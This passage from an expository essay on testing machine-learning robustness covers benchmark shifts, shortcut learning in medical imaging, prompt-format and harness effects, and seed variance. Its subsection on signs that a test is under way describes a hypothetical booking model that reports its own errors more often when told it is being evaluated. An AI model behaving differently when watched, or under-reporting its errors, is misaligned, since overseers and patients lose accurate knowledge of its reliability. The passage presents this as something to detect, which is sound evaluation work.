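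To test the stability of single predictions, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip probability is the share of comparisons, usually between neighboring frames, in which the predicted label changes. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 neighboring pairs, so three label changes give a flip probability of 10 percent. For noise, they compared each frame with the clean image instead. The score does not depend on the correct label. They also found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defense that attackers had already bypassed, still made predictions considerably more stable under these everyday changes, which complicates the adversarial definition of robustness.

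### Photographs that nobody altered

Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C to indicate general gains in robustness, because its corruptions are so varied. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested that expectation on 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, using about a billion predictions. Some conditions were artificial, like the corruptions and small adversarial changes. Others were natural shifts, which used unmodified photographs collected in a new way. ImageNetV2, for example, repeats the process used to collect the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. People had checked the labels, and humans do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so bad images are unlikely to explain a model's drop in accuracy between the two.

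Comparing models across such a shift is less simple than it looks. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 percent and another that falls from 90 to 76 percent. The second is more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plotted 78 standard models, trained without any special measures, and fitted a curve *β* that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. Effective robustness is the distance from this curve:

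*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy after the shift. If the curve predicts 68 percent for the first model and 80 percent for the second, their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points.

A training method can raise *ρ* and still make a model worse by lowering its accuracy both before and after the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy after the shift with the method minus the accuracy after the shift without it. For example, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video clips, where a model is scored on the worst frame among near-identical neighbors. But among models with the ResNet-50 architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by 8.5 points on average. The adversarially trained models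 did better on the worst frames than their accuracy on the original frames would predict, but that original accuracy was so much lower that ordinary models were still more accurate on the worst frames.

On new photographs like those in ImageNetV2, most methods meant to make models robust left them on the curve. The main exception was training on far more data, but even that didn't help consistently. One model trained on a larger set of image classes gained 2.1 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, came out slightly below the curve. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

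Gains in robustness to artificial shifts hardly carried over to ImageNetV2. Across the models with special training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the variation. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

There were exceptions on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Training with a combination of artificial distortions gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points there and was also more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that performance on particular corruptions may predict performance under particular natural shifts, even though the average over many corruptions does not. So a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of how well a model will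 handle images from a new source, and the model should be tested on images from that source.

Results also depend on how researchers select the images. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models slightly better than ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by at least eight points for every point gained on ImageNet. A test made from one model's mistakes is hardest for that model and may be a poor measure of how difficult the photographs are.

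Like the corruption scores, these results are historical, so a tester who wants *ρ* for a current model has to fit a new curve to current models. If the model was trained on a large part of the web, the tester also has to decide again which images count as its home distribution, because ImageNet may be no closer to the model's training data than ImageNetV2 is.

### A change of hospital

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, most of them cropped from scientific publications, with more than 112,000 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital.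 Because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, any consistent difference between the sources, such as the typeface of a label, predicted the disease perfectly.

The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so if we count only the part above guessing, losing half would take a perfect score of 1 down to 0.75. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, described the result as accuracy falling by half, which could mislead readers into thinking that correct answers dropped from, say, 90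 to 45 percent.

The researchers then reversed the test by training on the Spanish images. They expected fewer accidental differences between the images of sick and healthy patients in this set, because both groups came from the same region. Performance still dropped on the outside images. Simpler networks did no better, so excess complexity was not the cause. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labeling is unlikely to explain it.

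To find out what the networks used instead, the researchers edited X-rays. Many X-rays carry a small marker that shows left or right, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers of one positive and one negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None affected the positive image as strongly as the marker did, and only about four affected the negative image as strongly. Because only the marker changed, the experiment shows that it influenced the output, which a heat map alone could not establish.

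An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shows that a good internal score can be misleading. A network trained on images from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 at a third. The researchers also tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the test images from the first two systems, so the network could have achieved most of its score there by recognizing the hospital system.

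Models sometimes do well on external tests. *CheXternal* (2021) compared eight chest X-ray networks with radiologists. On external data, none did significantly worse than the radiologists and five did significantly better. On photographs of X-rays, the performance of all eight dropped, but only three did significantly worse than the radiologists. Because the minimum level here is the radiologists' performance, a network can lose several points and still pass.

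Good accuracy on external data doesn't show which features a network uses. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that uses male anatomy as a cue gains accuracy in both. The external test then supports the claim that accuracy stays stable in the named hospital, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on the lungs. To find out, a tester needs to make edits like the swapped markers or examine the data directly.

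*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks datasets for shortcuts using "detectives", classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If a detective can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, a model trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. Detectives for sharpness and contrast could do this in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. An engineer can run this check before training a model on the dataset.

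### Shifts that the model causes

A list of six hospitals works as a domain because the hospitals exist before the test. A bank that predicts loan defaults has no such list because its predictions affect who applies and who repays. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because it expects a default, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

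They write *θ* for the model's weights and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that follows when someone deploys the model with those weights. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(*θ*) = E[ ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) ], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *Z* is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Unlike in ordinary training, where the distribution is fixed, every change to the weights also changes the distribution.

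Perdomo and colleagues work through a small example with a biased coin, and it fits the bank equally well. Let *X* be +1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + *θX*, and the true probability is

½ + *μX* + *εθX*

where *μ* is the real difference between the groups and *ε* is the strength of the model's influence. Take 0.2 for both. Before the bank uses any predictions, 70 percent of risky applicants default. It trains a model that predicts 70 percent and raises their interest, and the rate climbs to 74 percent. Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 74 percent, which pushes the rate to 74.8 percent. The sequence settles at 75 percent, where prediction and outcome agree and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

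In this example, the model with the lowest loss predicts an 83.3 percent chance of default for risky applicants, of whom 76.7 percent then default. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction lowers the error because it makes people easier to predict, with risky applicants defaulting more often and safe ones less often. A low performative risk is therefore not evidence that the bank's customers are better off.

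In the terms of the tolerance definition, the modifier is deployment. Perdomo and colleagues describe *D*(*θ*) as the result of an intervention that sets the weights to *θ*. The domain is hard to specify because decision-makers generally don't know how the population will respond. They can instead assume a limit on the response. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a small change in the weights moves the distribution by at most a proportional amount. If the weights' influence on the distribution is weak enough, and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), retraining converges to a stable model.

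This theorem is more an illustration than a guarantee for deep learning, because the loss of a deep network does not have such a simple shape. It also requires that deploying the same model at different times produces the same distribution. Loan applicants who learn from each other how to game a model would break that condition.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle of fitting a model and watching the distribution shift, and reviews methods that try to anticipate the shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) states that predictions cause such shifts whenever they concern people. That seems too strong. A network's reading of an X-ray cannot change whether the patient had pneumonia when the technician took the image, although it may affect which patients come next month.

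A bank can still test for such shifts by introducing its model at a few branches and, after a year, comparing their defaults with those at similar branches without it. The result supports a claim about those branches over that year. To support a broader claim, the bank has to keep measuring, because customers elsewhere may react differently once all branches use the model.

### The layout of a question

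A tester can change a language model's results without changing the task. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts. A prompt might introduce a text with "Passage" and a colon or with "PASSAGE" and a line break, and it might label the possible answers with letters or Roman numerals. The researchers generated these variants from rules restricted to choices that people typically make. The words stayed the same apart from capitals, so the meaning did too.

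One study sampled 10 prompt formats for each of 53 tasks and computed the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and extra training to follow instructions did not remove this sensitivity to format.

Trying every format on every question is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a search program, FormatSpread. It estimates the accuracy of each format and updates the estimate after every small batch of questions. It uses half of its evaluations on formats that could be the best and the other half on formats that could be the worst. For GPT-3.5, the search covered 320 formats at an average of under 10 dollars per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst formats.

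Prompt format can also change which model scores higher. In a comparison of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights, when one model led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14 percent of the time. In 76 percent of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair.

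A small spread in scores between formats can be partly due to chance. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and a tester scores it on a different set of 1,000 questions for each format, the best and worst scores among ten equally good formats would still differ by about four points. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every format, which reduces this effect, and chance cannot explain a spread of 76 points. The spread also tends to grow with the number of formats tried, so a report of the spread should include the number of formats.

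The models in this study are several generations old, so a current model may not have a spread of 7.5 points. Sclar and colleagues' advice to report the range of accuracy over plausible formats still applies to any model. Whether the format counts as an input or as a test condition depends on who picks it. Someone who types a question into a chatbot also picks its format, so the format is part of the input. When a company's software inserts every question into one fixed template, the format is part of the system and changes only if the template does.

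### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can matter far more than the layout of a prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. To play, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember from earlier turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

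| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them is 45 points at high effort and about 80 at low effort. The table also shows that the effect of one test condition can depend on another. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. The claim "Astra's score is robust to reasoning effort" is therefore true or false depending on the harness, so a claim about effort has to name the harness.

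The model cannot make a move without some harness, so no score exists for the model alone. Whether the harness is part of the system or something that changes around it therefore depends on what the claim is about. If a company sells Astra only with its own memory software, the two form one product, and a tester can hold the harness fixed and vary the games. That test gives no assurance to a customer who connects the model to other software. For this customer the harness is a modifier, and a drop of 45 points exceeds any tolerance anyone is likely to accept.

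ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Equal conditions are reasonable for a league table, but they can still favor one competitor, as they did with the prompt formats. A model trained to build on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. Human players, whose results are the benchmark's baseline, kept their memories from one move to the next.

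OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar case in July. It describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

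Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 percent.

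ARC Prize also gave Astra a harness in which the model could write and run programs. It describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the human players had no such help. The same description fits the other two harnesses to a lesser degree, since each supplies some of the memory the model uses to play.

### Signs that a test is under way

Another test condition is whether the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. The hospital might stamp "TEST" on every X-ray it uses to check its network. If the stamp affects the output, the measured accuracy holds only for stamped images, and patients' images have no stamp. For a language model, the equivalent might be a notice that an evaluation is in progress, an invented name such as "Hospital A" or a puzzle with a suspiciously neat solution.

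These tests usually measure a behavior. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to book appointments and wants to know how often the model reports its own booking errors. The tester writes pairs of scenarios that are identical except that one includes a sentence announcing an evaluation, then compares the reporting rates with and without that sentence.

Sorting ordinary test runs by whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test risks the same mistake as comparing the portable scanner with the fixed one, although it would be easier. The runs that mention a test may involve stranger or harder cases, which may themselves change the reporting rate. A model can also react to a sign of testing without mentioning it. The tester can control the sentence in the prompt but cannot directly control how the model classifies its situation.

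If the model reports 95 percent of its errors with the notice and 80 percent without it, the notice affects its reporting, and the hospital should not rely on the 95 percent. If both rates are 95 percent, the model is robust to this one sentence. It may still have recognized both scenarios as tests from the invented names, so the hospital would have to repeat the comparison with real appointment records before expecting the same rate in daily use.

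## Testing against changes in architecture and training

The tests in the last section left the network's weights alone. Changing the seed, the order of the images, the learning rate or the number of layers requires training a new network, so a claim about such changes isn't about the network now running in the hospital. It may be about the training procedure, for example "this recipe gives about 92 percent accuracy whatever the seed", or about a finding, such as "adding rotated images to the training data raises accuracy", which could hold for one seed and fail for another.

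### How to run the test

The tester first chooses one set of test data for every network, then varies one factor, keeps the rest of the training regimen constant, and retrains many times. The tester reports the whole spread of results, because the best run alone would mislead and an average can hide a few failures.

Varying one factor at a time doesn't divide the spread into neat shares, however. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the loss of small language models trained five times with new starting weights, five times with a new data order and five times with both. The standard deviations were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. If the two sources of randomness simply added up, the last figure would be

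√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

Five runs give only a rough estimate, but earlier work supports it. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights made the final networks disagree as much as a new seed did. Jordan (2023) repeated their experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and confirmed the result, although it depended on how long the networks trained. Since training can amplify almost any small difference, engineers who fix the data order but not the starting weights gain little stability.

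### Equal on the ordinary test, unequal elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Engineers can't distinguish these models with the ordinary test, so which one they get depends on the seed or some other arbitrary detail.

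D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate *β* at which an infected person infects others and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The values *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 give the same rate, 0.2, as *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with less than 5 percent with the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*.

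They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on the new task) 30 times. The BiT copies differed in their seed and in how the new weights were initialized. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on three of the ImageNet-C corruptions at full strength and on ObjectNet, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

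| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Chance can't explain the spread in accuracy on pixelated images. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy of about 20 percent, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but D'Amour and colleagues measured 2.4. Keeping the copy with the best score on ordinary images wouldn't avoid the problem, because that score hardly predicted a copy's accuracy on the corrupted images.

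D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the proper evidence does. If the metal marker beside bedridden patients predicts the labels better than their lungs do, every seed should produce an X-ray network that relies on the marker. If the lungs alone are enough, some seeds may produce networks that use the lungs and others may produce networks that use the marker. Retraining with different seeds can therefore help engineers identify which failure they have. If all the retrained networks do equally badly in a new hospital, the engineers should suspect their data. If the results vary widely, some of the networks may already be usable, and the engineers need a test to find them.

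The evidence from medicine is less clear-cut. The performance of ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test images. The new camera contributed only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and results vary more on small samples, but the difference was unlikely to be due to sample size alone (*p* = 0.007). Among copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied conspicuously on two skin types. Chance could easily explain the variation on one (*p* = 0.29) and less easily on the other (*p* = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory, which seems right because they checked four skin types, and one low *p*-value in four is not very surprising.

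### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model from Google that researchers fine-tune for particular tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top. On new examples from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

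McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on crude rules. One such rule is that a sentence follows from another if all its words occur there. The rule fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across the copies and averaged 19 percent, where guessing would give 50. Depending on the copy, a researcher who tested only one might have concluded either that BERT ignores word order completely or that it does somewhat better than chance.

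However, no copy got more than 4 percent right on pairs that turn a passive sentence into the wrong active one, so this failure is robust to the seed.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the training loss has many equally good low points and that chance determines which one a run reaches. They also expected more variation if pre-training were repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. They found that behavior on tests like HANS depends on the pre-training seed as well. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed greatly in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

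### Lucky seeds and better networks

A spread in test accuracy between training runs doesn't prove that some of the networks are better than others. Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half, so their higher scores had come mostly from chance success on particular images.

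To estimate how much networks really differ, Jordan compares the observed spread with the spread that luck alone would produce. Let *ε_i* be the share of runs that misclassify image *i*, and *n* the number of test images. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the accuracy is

(1/*n*²) · Σ *ε_i*(1 − *ε_i*)

For CIFAR-10, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly below the observed 0.149. The estimate of real differences is therefore √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points.

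For classifiers with two possible answers, Jordan derives a shortcut that requires no retraining. The variance due to luck is roughly the error rate divided by 2*n*. This assumes that the runs' votes are well calibrated, so that among images that 30 percent of the runs label "pneumonia", about 30 percent really show it. For the X-ray network, with an error rate of 8 percent and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation is

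√(0.08 / 2000) ≈ 0.0063

or 0.63 points. The accuracies of ten equally good networks would then typically span about two points. A claim that no seed changes accuracy by more than one point could fail this test although nothing is wrong with the training. With 10,000 images, the span shrinks to about 0.6 points.

Jordan found that seeds hardly matter except in unstable fine-tuning and under distribution shift. When BERT was fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, the estimated real differences between copies had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Jordan could not explain the larger differences on sketches, but his results fit those of D'Amour and McCoy, who also found copies that were practically equal on familiar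 data and clearly unequal on unfamiliar data.

### Seeds in recent language models

Training a large language model costs so much that few laboratories repeat it. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training of small ones, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word. These diverged early in training, then slowly converged again in larger models but never in smaller ones. Larger models may therefore vary less between seeds, although models that agree about the next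 word may still disagree on a test like HANS.

Fine-tuning can be much less stable. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on one task and 18.2 points on another, where accuracy averaged 69.6 percent. A spread that large suggests that some runs failed to learn the task at all.

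In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They tested the effect of the random seed only after spending weeks comparing training data and recipes. One configuration, repeated with three seeds, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference they had been trying to interpret. All three models wrote their reasoning in Greek throughout, so the training procedure was robust to the seed for reasoning language but not for score.

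They also calculated how many runs a proper comparison would need. To detect a difference *Δ* between two recipes with 90 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each recipe needs about

*n* = 2 · (3.24 · *σ* / *Δ*)²

runs, where *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds. With *σ* at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per recipe and one of 3.2 points takes 40. These numbers are themselves shaky, because *σ* comes from three runs and the formula assumes a bell curve, whereas two runs agreed closely and one collapsed. If one run in three really does collapse, a tester who tries three seeds will miss the problem 30 percent of the time.

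An effect measured in one training run may not hold when the model is trained again with a different random seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models improve if they train on artificial sequences before text. With three seeds, the ordinary models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent on a set of tasks, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the ordinary models' scores. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either that the extra training helped or that it hurt. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which compares two goals for reinforcement learning (training by reward), results varied more between seeds than between goals. Under one goal, the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically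 significant within its own run, but a significance test within one run doesn't account for variation between runs.

### Changing the weights of a finished network

Engineers can also alter a network's weights after training. They may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or run the network on analog chips whose electrical noise slightly disturbs the weights. Here the claim is again about one particular network, with its weights as the modifier.

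Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a brightness of 0.5, and weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so the steps between them are about 0.0008 and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.0004. Even if every rounding error pushed the score the same way, the score would change by no more than

1000 × 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.2

An image with a score of 0.5 is therefore safe. Four bits allow only 16 values, and the worst-case change in the score rises to about 3.3. But most of the errors cancel, and the typical change is 0.06 if we treat them as random. The image with a score of 0.5 will almost certainly keep its label, while one with a score of 0.05 has about a one in five chance of losing it. Overall accuracy may barely change if few patients are this close to the cutoff, so a tester who cares about single diagnoses should again count the changed labels.

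In a deep network, errors pass from layer to layer, so no short calculation gives their effect and the tester has to measure it. Rounding and noise require different tests. Rounding to a given format normally produces the same weights every time, so testing one altered network per format is enough. Noise differs each time, so the tester has to draw it many times and report the spread of the results.

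A claim about robustness to reduced precision must also state the precision of the original weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B ships with part of its weights already in a four-bit format. Calling those weights "robust to four-bit storage" would be uninformative, since users receive them in that format.

### Comparing architectures

In the table above, BiT does far better than ResNet-50 on damaged images, but that is no evidence for its architecture, because BiT is also larger and was trained on 300 million more images. In a fair comparison, the tester trains both architectures on the same data with the same amount of computation, using several seeds for each. The tester also puts equal effort into choosing each architecture's settings, which may differ. In Jordan's experiments, doubling the best learning rate increased the real variance between runs about fivefold,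 so a learning rate that suits only one architecture might by itself make the other look unstable.

"The same amount of computation" can refer to training a model or running it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared models that take similar amounts of computation to run. Their four models, from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, differ by a factor of 1.7 in total size, but the number of weights active at each step differs by only 11 percent. Two are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each piece of text draw directly on the pieces before it. The two from NVIDIA replace most of the attention with layers that keep a running summary of the earlier text. After fine-tuning, all four reasoned in the language of the question about 98 percent of the time.

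That finding held despite the change of architecture and differences in pre-training, where each company had used its own data. If the results had differed between models, it would have been impossible to tell whether the architecture or the pre-training data was responsible. Like Levins's use of dissimilar models, a loosely controlled comparison can therefore support a claim that a finding is robust, but it can't identify the cause when the finding fails to hold.

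The same reasoning applies to the older change from convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, to transformers. ResNet-50 is convolutional and BERT is a transformer, and in both cases copies that match on ordinary tests perform differently on unfamiliar data. These experiments can't show which architecture varies more, because the ResNet-50 networks labeled photographs and the BERT networks compared sentences. Architecture probably affects the amount of variation. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on examples that fitted two different rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others varied considerably.

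### Results, procedures and parameter values

The philosopher of science Koray Karaca distinguishes the robustness of an experimental result from that of the procedure that produced it. A result is robust if different means of detection lead to it, which is the sense Wimsatt had in mind. A procedure is robust if it keeps working when the data it receives vary. This distinction is useful for neural networks whether they are experimental procedures or only tools for analyzing data, which is debatable. If ten networks with different architectures all find pneumonia in one image, the diagnosis is a robust result, but all ten training recipes might still fail with another hospital's images. A recipe can also give 92 percent accuracy with every hospital's data even though the networks it produces disagree about that one patient.

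Florian Boge uses the term "inverse parametric robustness" for parameter values staying the same when conditions change. He calls it inverse because researchers usually vary a parameter and observe the result. If a parameter represents something real, such as the mass of a particle, different datasets should lead to similar values. Boge found that complex simulations in particle physics often fail this test because physicists have to adjust the values to each context. This makes it hard to say what the values mean.

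Neural networks usually fail a test for stable weights too, partly for a trivial reason. If we swap two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function from a different list of weights. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. A claim that the weights are stable therefore needs a distance function that ignores the order of the units.

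Other internal features can vary less. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from their models' internal activations, and found these activations similar across seeds. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research on the 100 copies of BERT found that the weights of copies that handled word order fairly well lay in a different valley of the training loss from the weights of those that did not.

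### Is this only reproducibility?

One can object that a test with new seeds measures reproducibility rather than robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh discuss retraining under reproducibility, and Jordan describes variation between runs as an obstacle to reproducing results.

The objection confuses reproducibility with robustness, and a training procedure can have either without the other. Suppose Kirouane and Petrocheilos had made their training program fully deterministic. Seed 42 would then give 76.2 percent every time, so the result would be reproducible. Seed 43 would still give 68.7 percent, so the procedure would not be robust to the seed at a tolerance of five points. Conversely, a program whose processors add numbers in a varying order may never produce the same weights twice and yet always give an accuracy between 91.5 and 92.5 percent.

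The tolerance definition covers both exact repetition and retraining, with different modifiers. Exact repetition keeps the seed fixed and changes the time or the machine, while retraining changes the seed. It would be sensible to call the first "reproducibility" and the second "robustness to the seed", but researchers don't do this consistently, so they need to state in the claim which one they mean.

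The objection has some force for users of a single finished network, because networks that a hospital never installs don't harm its patients. Seed variation matters to patients when the manufacturer retrains the network or when the hospital relies on published tests of a different copy. A useful claim would then be: "With the same 50,000 X-rays and each of 20 listed seeds, this training recipe produces networks whose accuracies on 10,000 images from a named second hospital differ by at most two percentage points."

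## Setting the range of changes, the measure and the tolerance

Suppose the engineers choose accuracy as the target and the scanner as the modifier. Their X-ray network is right for 92 percent of patients on the home scanner and for 91, 90, 89, 88 and 80 percent on five other scanners. The hospital accepts a drop of up to five points. Whether the network is robust to a change of scanner still depends on which scanners count, how the engineers measure each drop and how they combine the drops into one result.

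### Why no network is robust to everything

Freiesleben and Grote think it generally makes little sense to claim robustness to every possible change, because there are always some deployment data on which a model's performance drops. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state roughly that if every possible relation between inputs and correct answers counts equally, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data.

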